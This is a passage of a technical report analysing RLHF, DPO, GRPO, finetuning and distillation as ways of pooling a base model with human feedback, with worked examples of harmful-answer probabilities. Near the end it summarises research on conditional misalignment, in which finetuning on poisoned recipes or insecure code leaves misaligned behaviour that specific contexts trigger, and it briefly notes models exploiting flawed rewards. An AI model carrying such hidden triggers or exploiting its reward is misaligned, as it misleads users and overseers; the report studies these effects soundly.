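The sharpening comes from an entropy term. Apart from a constant, the average reward equals −KL(π‖h) − H(π), where the entropy H(π) measures how spread out π is. Maximising the RLHF objective is therefore the same as minimising

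β KL(π‖p) + KL(π‖h) + H(π).

The logarithmic pool minimises the first two terms. The third term penalises variety, so adding a bonus of H(π) to the objective would cancel it and give the strict logarithmic pool in the table.

All these weights assume that r is on the Bradley–Terry scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so β means little unless the scale of the reward is known. Some developers replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The objective and its optimum keep the same form, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains, but h no longer describes people's choices.

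### Unanimity and updating

The exponent also breaks unanimity preservation. If h and p are the same distribution, the optimum is proportional to p^(1+1/β) instead of p. With the example's base model and β = 0.1, this would raise the probability of the useful answer from 60% to 99.95%. The optimum equals the base model only when every response has the same reward, which makes h uniform.

External Bayesianity fails for the same reason. Updating both sources on a likelihood L multiplies the optimum by L^(1+1/β) instead of L. For example, a filter that halves the weight of every harmful response halves the odds of harm when a developer applies it to the finished model. Applying it to both p and h beforehand divides those odds by 2^11 = 2,048 at β = 0.1. An outright ban is an exception because it multiplies weights by zero or one, and raising these numbers to a positive power does not change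 them. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that weighted products of this kind give the same result whether one eliminates options before or after pooling.

One Bayesian property still holds when only the base model changes. Multiplying p by L also multiplies the optimum by L, up to normalization, because p has a weight of one in the product. This is individualwise Bayesianity restricted to one member, a form that Razo and Cohen distinguish from external Bayesianity. A developer who holds the reward fixed therefore gets the same result by filtering the base model before RLHF or the tuned model afterwards. The property does not extend to h unless β = 1. At β = 0.1, halving a response's weight in h alone divides its odds by 1,024.

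### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the optimum also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/p(y)] + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the unknown β log Z cancels. The probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

σ(β log[π*(y₁)/p(y₁)] − β log[π*(y₂)/p(y₂)]),

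where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the language model under training in the place of π* and adjusts it until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. It needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training.

DPO has the same pool as its target. Dumoulin and colleagues showed that the quantity fitted to comparisons in this way recovers h. In DPO that quantity is (π/p)^β, so π is proportional to p × h^(1/β). Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this method rules out no reward function as long as p is never zero. They used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts, which makes the exponents on p and h sum to 11 and 3 respectively.

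Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence holds only under a hidden condition: the RLHF optimum must give the response that people prefer the higher probability. The optimum can fail to do so. Suppose the base model produces answer A 100 times as often as B, and annotators prefer B 75% of the time. At β = 0.5 the odds shift by a factor of nine towards B, which leaves A 11 times as likely. (At β = 0.1 the factor is about 59,000, and B wins easily.)

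But the derivation of DPO does not need the condition. The formula for the annotator's choice depends only on how far π has moved the odds away from p, whichever response ends up ahead, and RLHF and DPO have the same optimum in this example too. The example does show that the base model can outweigh the annotators in ordering two responses, and that the DPO loss can fall while the model still favours the worse one. Yang and colleagues propose adding constraints that push the preferred response ahead, which in pooling terms prevents the base model from reversing a human ranking.

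### Feedback as evidence

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) divides the pooling literature into axiomatic approaches, which look for a rule with desirable properties, and Bayesian ones, which update on each expert's opinion. The failures of unanimity and external Bayesianity are axiomatic objections, and they don't apply if the feedback is evidence rather than a second opinion.

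Korbak and colleagues treat the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the optimum as the posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the full likelihood, so the weights need not sum to one. Equal rewards leave the prior unchanged, as uninformative evidence should. The property that survives for updates to p is then that the order of the evidence does not affect the posterior.

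In their view, the Bayesian account has the practical benefit of separating the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. To stop a chatbot from cursing, for example, a developer can define the target as the base model's distribution restricted to responses without curses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. The developer can then approximate this target by finetuning the model, or by sampling from the base model and discarding every response that contains a curse.

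A likelihood has to be the probability of some piece of evidence, however, and it isn't obvious what the evidence is in RLHF. Korbak and colleagues use the assumption that the model is optimal with respect to the reward, which restates the goal more than it reports an observation. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* more cautiously calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. One can construct a suitable event. At β = 0.1, the optimum is the distribution of a response from the base model, given that ten independent draws from h all matched it. But the data don't determine whether there should be ten draws, one or fifty. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings.

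RLHF has a second difficulty, even at β = 1. As with the two doctors' opinions, a product has to be divided by any prior that its members share, and RLHF skips this step. According to Razo and Cohen, Dietrich and List consider the omission plausible only if the members share no background information. Annotators and the writers of the training text share a great deal of it, including a language and many conventions about what a normal answer looks like. In the extreme case that the annotators' prior was p itself, the division would cancel the base model and leave only h.

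Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give the evidence a clear meaning. They call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to a fixed reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of this is σ(r(y) − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of the reference. If the developer trains on the logarithm of this probability instead of on r, the optimum at β = 1 is

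π*(y) ∝ p(y) × P(good | y),

which by Bayes' rule is exactly the base model's distribution given that the response is good.

The change matters most among responses that are already good. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on the raw reward with β = 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 10, although few people would notice the difference in quality. The transformed reward multiplies those odds by only 1.01. For responses much worse than the reference, the two rewards have almost the same effect, so bad responses still lose most of their probability.

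In the three-response example, with the refusal as the reference, the transformed reward gives (0.844, 0.139, 0.017). The harmful answer is twice as likely as under the raw reward. Annotators in the example prefer it to the refusal in 2% of comparisons, and the posterior is computed as if such a verdict proved that the answer is good. A smaller β would reduce the harmful answer's probability, but this amounts to requiring several independent favourable verdicts, and we would again have to choose how many.

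The transformation also gives a principled way to combine several rewards. If the judgements are independent for a given prompt and response, adding the transformed rewards multiplies the probabilities, and the optimum is the base model conditioned on the response being good in every respect. For example, a response that beats the references 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness has the same total raw reward as one that beats them 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The sum of the transformed rewards is higher for the first response, because it is 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects.

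Wang and colleagues tested this by tuning a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, at many strengths of the KL penalty. When they trained for both together, the transformed rewards improved the model more than raw rewards did at every distance from the base model. With raw rewards, quality eventually declined as the model moved further away. These results support flattening high rewards, but they are weaker support for the Bayesian interpretation, since any transformation that flattened high rewards in a similar way might have worked as well.

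### What annotators are for

Whether feedback is evidence also depends on what developers ask annotators to do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Under *extension*, annotators try to judge as the designers would. Under *evidence*, they supply independent information about a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or about what a community finds acceptable. Under *authority*, they have a right to decide because they represent the public.

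OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, is Coyne's main example of extension. The researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and when selecting annotators they tended to reject people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In a paper from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this feedback as evidence. Rafailov and colleagues list both projects among those that optimised the same KL-penalised objective, even though the feedback meant different things.

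The multiplicative rule fits best where annotators give evidence about facts, though the right exponent still depends on how independent their errors are. It fits less well where they give evidence about a community's views. Coyne recommends recording the percentage on each side of a question, because the division of opinion is itself the fact to estimate. If the base model finds two responses equally likely and the community favours one by 60 to 40, RLHF at β = 0.1 turns this into 98 to 2. A later section discusses the effect on minority preferences. If annotators have authority, the requirement that a pool represent its members fairly becomes relevant again, but it is hard to see why the base model should be a member, since nobody authorised it to represent anyone.

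Mixing these roles causes further problems. Coyne considers authority and extension inconsistent, since annotators selected for agreeing with the designers cannot independently represent the public. Evidence and extension usually conflict too, unless the designers' aim is to track the facts or the community's standards. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury. InstructGPT's annotators were asked to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but their instructions did not specify whose standards to apply. A reward fitted to the annotators' answers may blend several roles, in which case it is neither a clean likelihood nor one person's opinion. Coyne suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree. Korbak and colleagues report that InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time.

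Coyne's remedy is to collect feedback on different qualities separately. Designers could decide on style, experts could judge facts, and a representative group could decide how a model should handle political controversies. The developer would still have to choose how much weight to give each reward.

### Whether closeness to the base model has value in itself

None of the three roles explains why the base model should influence the result at all. Korbak and colleagues argue that it should, even when the reward is perfect, because a language model ought to preserve a varied distribution and not just find the best output. They concede that in translation or summarisation one may want only the best text. But they argue that the full distribution is still useful for measuring the model's uncertainty, and that methods that use all of it often choose better outputs than taking the most likely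 one.

Alignment researchers disagreed about this argument online. Critics held that a model should usually give the response that looks best given its information, and that web text is not a fundamental standard. If a developer wants ten different answers to one question, they argued, the reward should directly favor variety. They saw the penalty as a useful tool for keeping the model exploring and preventing it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up with.

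Defenders of the penalty doubted that rewards will ever be good enough to make it unnecessary. If people cannot reliably recognise true answers to hard questions, a model that strays far from existing text will learn to exploit their mistakes. Staying close also means the reward model only has to be accurate on text that resembles the base model's. It also helps preserve the base distribution, which matters to anyone who wants a good predictor of the world that they can steer by conditioning.

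Most of these arguments are that staying close to the base model protects against a flawed reward, which the critics also accept as a reason. The two sides disagree about how good rewards can become and whether the finished model should be a decision-maker or a conditioned predictor. For an agent that carries out tasks, the critics have the better case, because the aim is to act well and the frequency of an action in old text is only a hint about which actions are sensible.

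### What training reaches

π* is the exact optimum, which a training run may not find. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on a task where the model continued film reviews. The true reward was known, because it was a classifier's score of how positive the continuations were. Over 22 runs with various settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the base model, even when PPO trained on the true reward. The two methods share an optimum, so the gap is due to how well each one approaches it.

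DPO can also miss the target. Its match with h assumes that the data show how often people prefer each response. If a pair appears only once in the data, the loss keeps falling without limit as the model moves the odds towards the winner. Yang and colleagues cite Fisch and others (2024), who found that the rewards implied by DPO tend towards infinity for this kind of reason, often leaving even the preferred responses with almost no probability. This can happen because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both can lose probability to text outside the data.

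Developers often do not fix β either. In *Lecture 10* of an online course on training language models, Lambert recounts that the first application of RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence. A controller adjusted β by at most 2% per step, raising it when the divergence exceeded the target and lowering it otherwise. The weights on p and h therefore depended on the chosen target. InstructGPT's developers added a term that rewarded the model for predicting pretraining text. Such a term penalises the KL divergence with the text's distribution as the first argument, the direction that leads to linear pooling, so the optimum was no longer a pure product.

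Stopping training early can have much of the same effect as a KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes an experiment by Gao and others in which an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence, but not the true reward that the score was a proxy for. According to the paper, the proof of convergence to a Bayesian posterior probably doesn't cover early stopping, though the practical results should be similar.

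Many recent developers have dropped the penalty. Lambert names the makers of the language models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples, and says that KL penalties are disappearing from the training of models that use tools. When Lambert and colleagues trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. This weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that reinforcement learning without the penalty leads to degeneration. It fits the critics' view better, since an automatic check is harder to exploit than a reward model.

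The base model still has some influence at β = 0, because training starts from it. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model restricted to correct answers, in their original proportions. At zero, every distribution over correct answers is equally good, however far it is from p. Lambert cites a 2026 paper by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs still tends towards solutions with a small KL divergence from the original model. When β = 0, the base model's influence depends on the learning algorithm and the length of training, not on β.

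## Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)

GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a language model on mathematics problems. DeepSeek later used it to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. Like the RLHF objective, the GRPO objective has the form of a reward minus β times a divergence from the base model. But GRPO computes both terms differently, so its optimum is not a logarithmic pool.

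### How the algorithm works

PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each response's actual reward with that prediction. The second network is typically about as large as the language model. GRPO drops it and instead compares the rewards of different responses to the same prompt.

The model first generates a group of G responses, and a reward model or an automatic check scores each one. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

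Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).

The result, Aᵢ, is the response's advantage. If one of four responses is correct and receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely and the tokens of those with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule limits how far the updates from one batch can move a token's probability. If all responses in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero.

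Finally, GRPO subtracts a penalty for leaving the base model. With u = p/π, the ratio of the base model's probability to the tuned model's, the penalty on each sampled token is

β(u − log u − 1).

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, β = 0.04 and a single update for each batch of responses.

### Which divergence the penalty follows

*DeepSeekMath* presents u − log u − 1 as an unbiased estimate of KL(π‖p), the divergence in the RLHF objective. The estimate's value is unbiased because the ratio u averages one over samples from π, so the first and last terms cancel on average and leave the average of log(π/p).

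Training, however, follows the gradient of the penalty. When π changes, the average penalty changes both because each response has a new penalty and because each response becomes more or less likely. Software that differentiates the estimate on a fixed set of samples misses the second effect. For a sampled response y, it computes (1 − u) times the gradient of log π(y), where u = p(y)/π(y). The gradient of log π(y) alone averages to zero over π. In the remaining term, the factor u turns the average over π into an average over p, which leaves the gradient of KL(p‖π).

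Vojnović and Yun made this point in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, adding that it is unclear whether GRPO's designers intended it. (They call KL(p‖π) the "reverse KL", while this report calls it the forward KL.) The term also appears in *DeepSeekMath*'s appendix, whose gradient formula contains β(p/π − 1). Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects also differentiate an estimate of the KL, and showed that this generally gives the wrong gradient.

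### The stationary policy

Vojnović and Yun then asked where GRPO comes to rest. A stationary policy is a distribution π that the algorithm would leave unchanged if it drew its groups from π. Let A(y) be the average advantage of response y in such groups. Combining the reward and the penalty, training pushes the log-probability of y with a strength of

A(y) + β(p(y)/π(y) − 1).

At a stationary policy, this push must be the same for every response, because otherwise the objective would improve if probability moved from one response to another. Advantages average zero in every group and p/π averages one, so the common value is zero. Solving for π gives

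π(y) = p(y) / (1 − A(y)/β).

A(y) depends on π, so this equation defines π only implicitly. Vojnović and Yun equivalently write A(y) as the difference between the advantage of y and the average advantage. With the penalty KL(π‖p), the condition would be π(y) ∝ p(y) exp(A(y)/β), which has the form of a logarithmic pool. GRPO replaces eˣ with 1/(1 − x), so it does not produce a logarithmic pool. It does not produce a linear pool either, because a linear pool minimises a weighted sum of KL(p‖π) and KL(h‖π), while GRPO has only the first of these terms and includes the feedback as an average advantage.

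Their two-answer example shows how much this matters. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reward always favours a over b, and the base model gives a a probability of 0.1. In groups of two, the winner has an advantage of 1 and the loser −1, however close their rewards are. The probability that a wins a comparison minus the probability that b wins, which Vojnović and Yun call the margin, is therefore 1. Answer b loses whenever the other response in its group is a, so A(b) = −π(a), and

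π(b) = 0.9 / (1 + π(a)/β).

At β = 0.04 the solution is π(a) = 0.964 and π(b) = 0.036. Logarithmic pooling with the same margin multiplies the odds in favour of a by e²⁵, so π(b) falls to about one in eight billion.

The next table gives the probability of the losing answer b for three values of β. Vojnović and Yun derived closed formulas for groups of two and for the limit of very large groups. The column for groups of 64 comes from solving the stationarity condition numerically.

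| β | Groups of 2 | Groups of 64 | Limit of large groups | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.014 | 0.0080 | 0.0004 |
| 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.0049 | 0.0013 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 0.0090 | 0.0012 | 0.00008 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ |

With groups of two, the losing answer's probability is roughly proportional to β. In the limit of large groups it is roughly proportional to β², because the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks as the losing answer becomes rare, and dividing by it makes that answer's advantage more negative. But for any finite group size G, no advantage can be lower than −√(G−1), so the probability becomes proportional to β again once β is small enough. Under the logarithmic pool, the losing answer's probability falls exponentially in 1/β.

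The difference comes from how strongly each penalty opposes a fall in π(b). The opposing force from GRPO's penalty grows in proportion to p/π, so a 25-fold reduction is enough to balance an advantage of about −1 at β = 0.04. The force from KL(π‖p) grows only in proportion to the logarithm of that ratio, so balancing the same advantage takes an enormous reduction.

### What this means for harmful answers

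With groups of two, no advantage is below −1, so every response keeps at least 1/(1 + 1/β) of its base probability. At β = 0.04, this minimum is 1/26, compared with about 1/200 for groups of 64. In a logarithmic pool, β = 0.06 is enough to reduce the probability of the losing answer in the example to one in a million. GRPO would need a β of about 0.000001 with groups of two, or 0.000009 with groups of 64.

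GRPO also discards some of the information in the rewards. In the earlier example, a useful answer, a refusal and a harmful answer had base probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30 and rewards of 3.91, 3.89 and 0. With groups of two and β = 0.04, the stationary policy is (0.984, 0.004, 0.012). The harmful answer is three times as likely as the refusal, though annotators preferred the refusal to it 98% of the time. Once the useful answer dominates, the other two are compared almost only with it, and both lose. A loss by 0.02 counts as much as a loss by 3.91, so the two keep nearly the 1:3 ratio they had in the base model. RLHF with the same β gives the refusal 9% and the harmful answer about 10⁻⁴³.

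This result depends on a fixed reward model. If a new human comparison decided each pair instead, the refusal would win almost half of its comparisons with the useful answer and end up at about 11%, while the harmful answer would still have 1.2%. Weaker preferences also narrow the gap between the two pooling rules. In the two-answer case, if a wins only 60% of comparisons, the margin is 0.2, and b keeps 18% under GRPO and 6% under the logarithmic pool.

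Under GRPO, the base model can keep some probability on a bad answer, but it can do little to suppress the preferred answer, a, and less than it can under logarithmic pooling. Vojnović and Yun show that with groups of two, a has a probability of at least 1 − (β/margin), which is 0.96 here, for any base probability above zero. If a had a base probability of one in a trillion, logarithmic pooling would give it 7%, while GRPO's stationary policy would give it at least 96%.

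These results describe an exact optimum. Vojnović and Yun ignore clipping, which is harmless if each batch gets one update, as in *DeepSeekMath*, because clipping then never takes effect. They also assume that training reaches a stationary policy, but a real run may stop long before that. In practice, an answer with one chance in a trillion would never be sampled, so it would never earn its reward. They treat a response as a single choice, but developers apply the penalty token by token. The limit of one twenty-sixth would then apply to each choice of token, and a harmful response that requires several bad choices could become rarer than the table shows.

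### Restoring the logarithmic pool

The penalty can be corrected by multiplying it by π(y)/π_old(y), where π_old is the model that generated the sample. This ratio is one at the moment of sampling, so the penalty's value doesn't change, but the ratio's gradient adds the missing effect of responses becoming more or less frequent. The penalty then acts as KL(π‖p), and the optimum has the logarithmic form p(y) exp(A(y)/β), although the advantages A(y) still depend on π. In the limit of large groups, Vojnović and Yun find that the preferred answer receives all the probability if β is small, and that several distributions can satisfy the stationarity condition if β is large.

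Full agreement with RLHF also requires dropping the division by the standard deviation. The advantage is then the reward minus the group mean, and the optimum is proportional to p(y) exp((1 − 1/G) r(y)/β). The factor 1 − 1/G arises because the group mean includes each response's own reward. It is equivalent to doubling β in groups of two, but to raising it by less than 2% in groups of 64. Dropping the division without correcting the penalty would leave the optimum in the 1/(1 − x) form.

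### What the estimators do in practice

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of gradient affects the finished model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. They compared GRPO's estimate with the plain log-ratio, log(π/p), either subtracting each from the reward or adding it to the loss, where the software differentiates it directly. They did not divide rewards by the standard deviation, so the comparison isolates the penalty.

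| Estimate | Where it enters | Gradient it gives on average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(π/p) | Reward | KL(π‖p) | Stable, most accurate |
| log(π/p) | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| u − log u − 1 | Reward | Neither divergence | Partial or complete collapse |
| u − log u − 1 | Loss (as in GRPO) | KL(p‖π), token by token | Stable, less accurate |

The plain log-ratio in the loss does not, on average, pull the model towards the base model and only adds noise. GRPO's version trained steadily but did worse than the log-ratio in the reward, which has the logarithmic pool as its optimum. At β = 0.05, using the log-ratio in the reward instead of GRPO's version improved Qwen's scores by 6% on mathematics and by 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Larger values of β made both versions worse.

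Shah and colleagues also found that GRPO's version kept KL(p‖π) lower and that the log-ratio produced less varied output, as expected from the theory. They say these measurements do not explain the difference in accuracy.

Other experiments give conflicting results about which divergence is better. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. They reduced the noise in the penalty by computing it exactly for the 32 most likely tokens at each step and sampling only the rest. Average accuracy over seven sets of questions was 42.3% with KL(p‖π) and 36.4% with KL(π‖p). Adding a term that encouraged variety raised accuracy with KL(π‖p) to 42.5%, which suggests that this penalty had let the model lose too much variety too early. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found that KL(π‖p) worked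 better for a small model on mathematics. They suspect that KL(p‖π) keeps more variety than mathematics needs.

Yao and colleagues also explain why the log-ratio cannot simply go into GRPO's reward. When answers are either right or wrong and the model is right with probability q, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximise 2 arcsin √q instead of q. Raising q from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. A penalty subtracted before normalisation is distorted in the same way, and all three models they trained with one collapsed. They instead calculate the advantages from the rewards alone and then subtract, for each token, the log-ratios of that token and all later ones. They include the later tokens because an early token can lead the model into text far from anything the base model would write.

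These studies compared accuracy on questions with known answers, where leaving a wrong answer at 1% probability barely lowers the score. None measured how much probability a harmful answer keeps, so the calculated difference between proportional and exponential suppression still lacks a direct test in a trained language model.

### Training without the penalty

Many developers avoid the question by setting β to zero. The developers of DAPO, an influential 2025 variant of GRPO, argued that a model should be free to explore. Dropping the penalty also saves memory, because the base model need not be loaded alongside the one in training. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) adopted DAPO and left out the penalty "to encourage exploration", and *AgentMath* (2025) did the same when training models to solve problems with tools. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also dropped the penalty in 2026. Shah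 and colleagues note that Prime-RL, a popular training library, seems to have removed its option for a KL term in the loss.

The evidence on whether setting β = 0 helps is mixed, and these examples do not establish what share of developers do it. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, GRPO's usual penalty raised the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on all six mathematics tests. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam, that model solved 47% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts with the penalty and 29% without it. The penalty lowered all six scores for the 30-billion-parameter model, though only from 53% to 51% on the AIME. The corrected penalty raised the larger model's AIME score to 64%, so even where removing a poorly designed penalty helps, correcting it may help more. Shah and colleagues got their best results on a code-reasoning task without any penalty, but needed one to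 keep training stable when the samples came from out-of-date versions of the model. Zhang and Ba found a small penalty necessary to prevent collapse and cite two large training runs from 2025 that kept the penalty.

Even when β is positive, the divergence is not always measured from the original p. Zhang and Ba measure it from a moving average of the tuned model's own parameters, which drifts away from the base model during training. *DeepSeekMath* also tests an iterative version that periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. In the two-answer example with groups of two, the losing answer's probability would drop from 3.6% to 0.14% after one replacement and to about 0.005% after another. Repeated replacements thus give GRPO the exponential suppression that a single round lacks, but each one loosens the tie to the base model.

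Lambert reports that developers now care more about a different kind of drift, between the model being updated and the slightly older copy that generated the samples. Their methods leave out tokens on which the two differ too much. This keeps each update reliable but doesn't limit how far the model moves from the base model over the whole of training, so it does not make the base model a member of any pool.

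When β = 0 and training starts from p, the base model still determines which responses are likely to come up in training. A response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in only about 6% of groups of 64, and one with a probability of 1 in a million appears in fewer than 1 group in 10,000. GRPO cannot reward a good response or penalise a harmful one until it appears in a group. Until then, the response's probability changes only as a side effect of training on other responses.

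## Supervised finetuning and distillation

In supervised finetuning, the developer supplies good responses, often written by people, and trains the model to predict them. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the prediction loss that leads to linear pooling. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists supervised finetuning with pretraining among the methods that minimise KL(data‖π).

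### Data shares as pool weights

Suppose a share λ of the training examples is ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining, and the rest are human demonstrations with distribution d. If the base model has learned its training text well, the ordinary text follows p, so the whole data set follows

λp(y) + (1 − λ)d(y).

This is the linear pool of p and d, weighted by their shares of the data, and it is the optimum for a sufficiently flexible model. The tuned model therefore responds as if it picked one of the two sources at random for each prompt and sampled from that source.

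In the earlier three-response example, the base model gave the harmful answer 30% of the time. If demonstrators give it 1% of the time and the finetuning data is 10% ordinary text, the tuned model gives it 3.9% of the time. The base model accounts for 3 of those 3.9 points, so the rate would still be 3% if the demonstrators never gave the harmful answer.

### When the base model is not a member of the pool

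If a developer starts from the base model and trains on demonstrations alone, λ = 0 and the optimum is d. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove a version of this for a model that already contains exact copies of an old and a new behaviour and learns only the weight w of the old one. If the data contain only the new behaviour, the loss rises with w, so the best w is zero. If a share λ of the data shows the old behaviour, the best w is exactly λ.

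A real training run stops before w reaches zero. In their model, training keeps lowering the log-odds of the old behaviour, at a rate proportional to w if the two behaviours never produce the same text. In that case, w eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to training time, so going from 1% to 0.5% takes about twice as long as going from 2% to 1%. The final value of w depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so nobody chose it as a pool weight.

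Supervised finetuning can severely damage old abilities. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and others (2025) in which models learned to navigate with absolute directions (north, east) and then had to use relative ones (left, right). Accuracy on the changed task was 80.8% before training. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, while supervised finetuning cut it to 1.3%.

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that forgetting had the same relationship to KL divergence from the base model under supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. Models finetuned on text from a model trained by reinforcement learning forgot no more than models trained by reinforcement learning did, so the target distribution seems to matter more than the algorithm. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the lower forgetting under reinforcement learning to training on the model's own samples,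 not to the KL penalty. Supervised finetuning caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training text every epoch, but text from the initial model alone was not enough.

A source's share of the data also stops being its weight when the sources cover different prompts. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, derive separate weights for each prompt x. If all sources supply equal amounts of data, source i has weight ρᵢ(x)/Σρⱼ(x), where ρᵢ(x) is the frequency of x among its prompts. If web text makes up 90% of a data set but contains no requests in chat format, it has zero weight on those requests. The model's answers to them then depend on the demonstrations and on how training on one kind of text generalises to another. Pooling theory does not cover this generalisation.

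### How context shifts the weights

A language model writes one token at a time, and a linear pool over whole texts does not average the sources' next-token probabilities with fixed weights. The pool gives an opening s the probability Σ wᵢpᵢ(s), and it gives s followed by token a the probability Σ wᵢpᵢ(s)pᵢ(a|s). Dividing one by the other gives the distribution of the next token:

Σ wᵢ(s) pᵢ(a|s), where wᵢ(s) = wᵢpᵢ(s) / Σ wⱼpⱼ(s).

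As Di and colleagues point out, wᵢ(s) is the posterior probability, by Bayes' rule, that source i wrote the opening.

Suppose one of a pool's two sources has a weight of 0.01, and each of the first three tokens is ten times as likely under it as under the other. Its odds start at 1:99 and grow tenfold with each token, so its weight rises from 0.01 to 0.09, 0.50 and then 0.91. From the fourth token onwards, the pool's output mostly follows that source. This is rare in text that the pool generates by itself, because the source's weight still averages 0.01 across such texts and so can reach 0.91 in at most 1.1% of them. But a user can cause it every time by putting the three tokens in the prompt.

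Adding good data dilutes a bad behaviour without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The finetuned model never gave a misaligned answer to "I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they changed the road trip to a fishing trip.

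They also mixed insecure computer code with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When it was instructed to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. We would expect such a small difference from Bayes' rule, because once the context identifies a source, that source's original share of the data hardly matters. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose more, from 31.2% to 43.3%. Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove the behaviour either.

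The linear pool explains only part of these results. The training data contained only bad code and recipes, not misaligned answers, so the models must have generalised from that data. The linear pool would fit only if the "source" were whatever character the model inferred from the bad data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean, contrasting data can even strengthen a behaviour tied to a particular context, whereas in a linear pool clean data can only lower the bad source's weight or leave it unchanged.

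### Two kinds of distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate one or more teacher models. In sample-based distillation, the teachers write responses and the student learns to predict them, which minimises KL(teacher‖π). In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and a teacher scores each token, which minimises KL(π‖teacher). Di and colleagues prove that with several teachers, the optimum is the linear pool of the teachers for sample-based distillation and the logarithmic pool for on-policy distillation.

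The logarithmic pool's weights do not change as the text grows, because the student writes the text and its opening is not evidence of which teacher will score it. When a teacher writes the text, the opening is evidence of which teacher wrote it.

Di and colleagues compare the two targets on a question with ten possible answers, one of them correct. An expert teacher with weight 0.9 gives the correct answer 99% of the time, and a teacher with weight 0.1 guesses at random. The linear pool gives the correct answer 90.1% of the time and the logarithmic pool 98.0%. The linear pool would do better if the expert gave the correct answer less than 76% of the time. The logarithmic pool's advantage when the expert is more reliable could help explain why on-policy distillation tends to preserve a skill when the student later learns from teachers that lack it.

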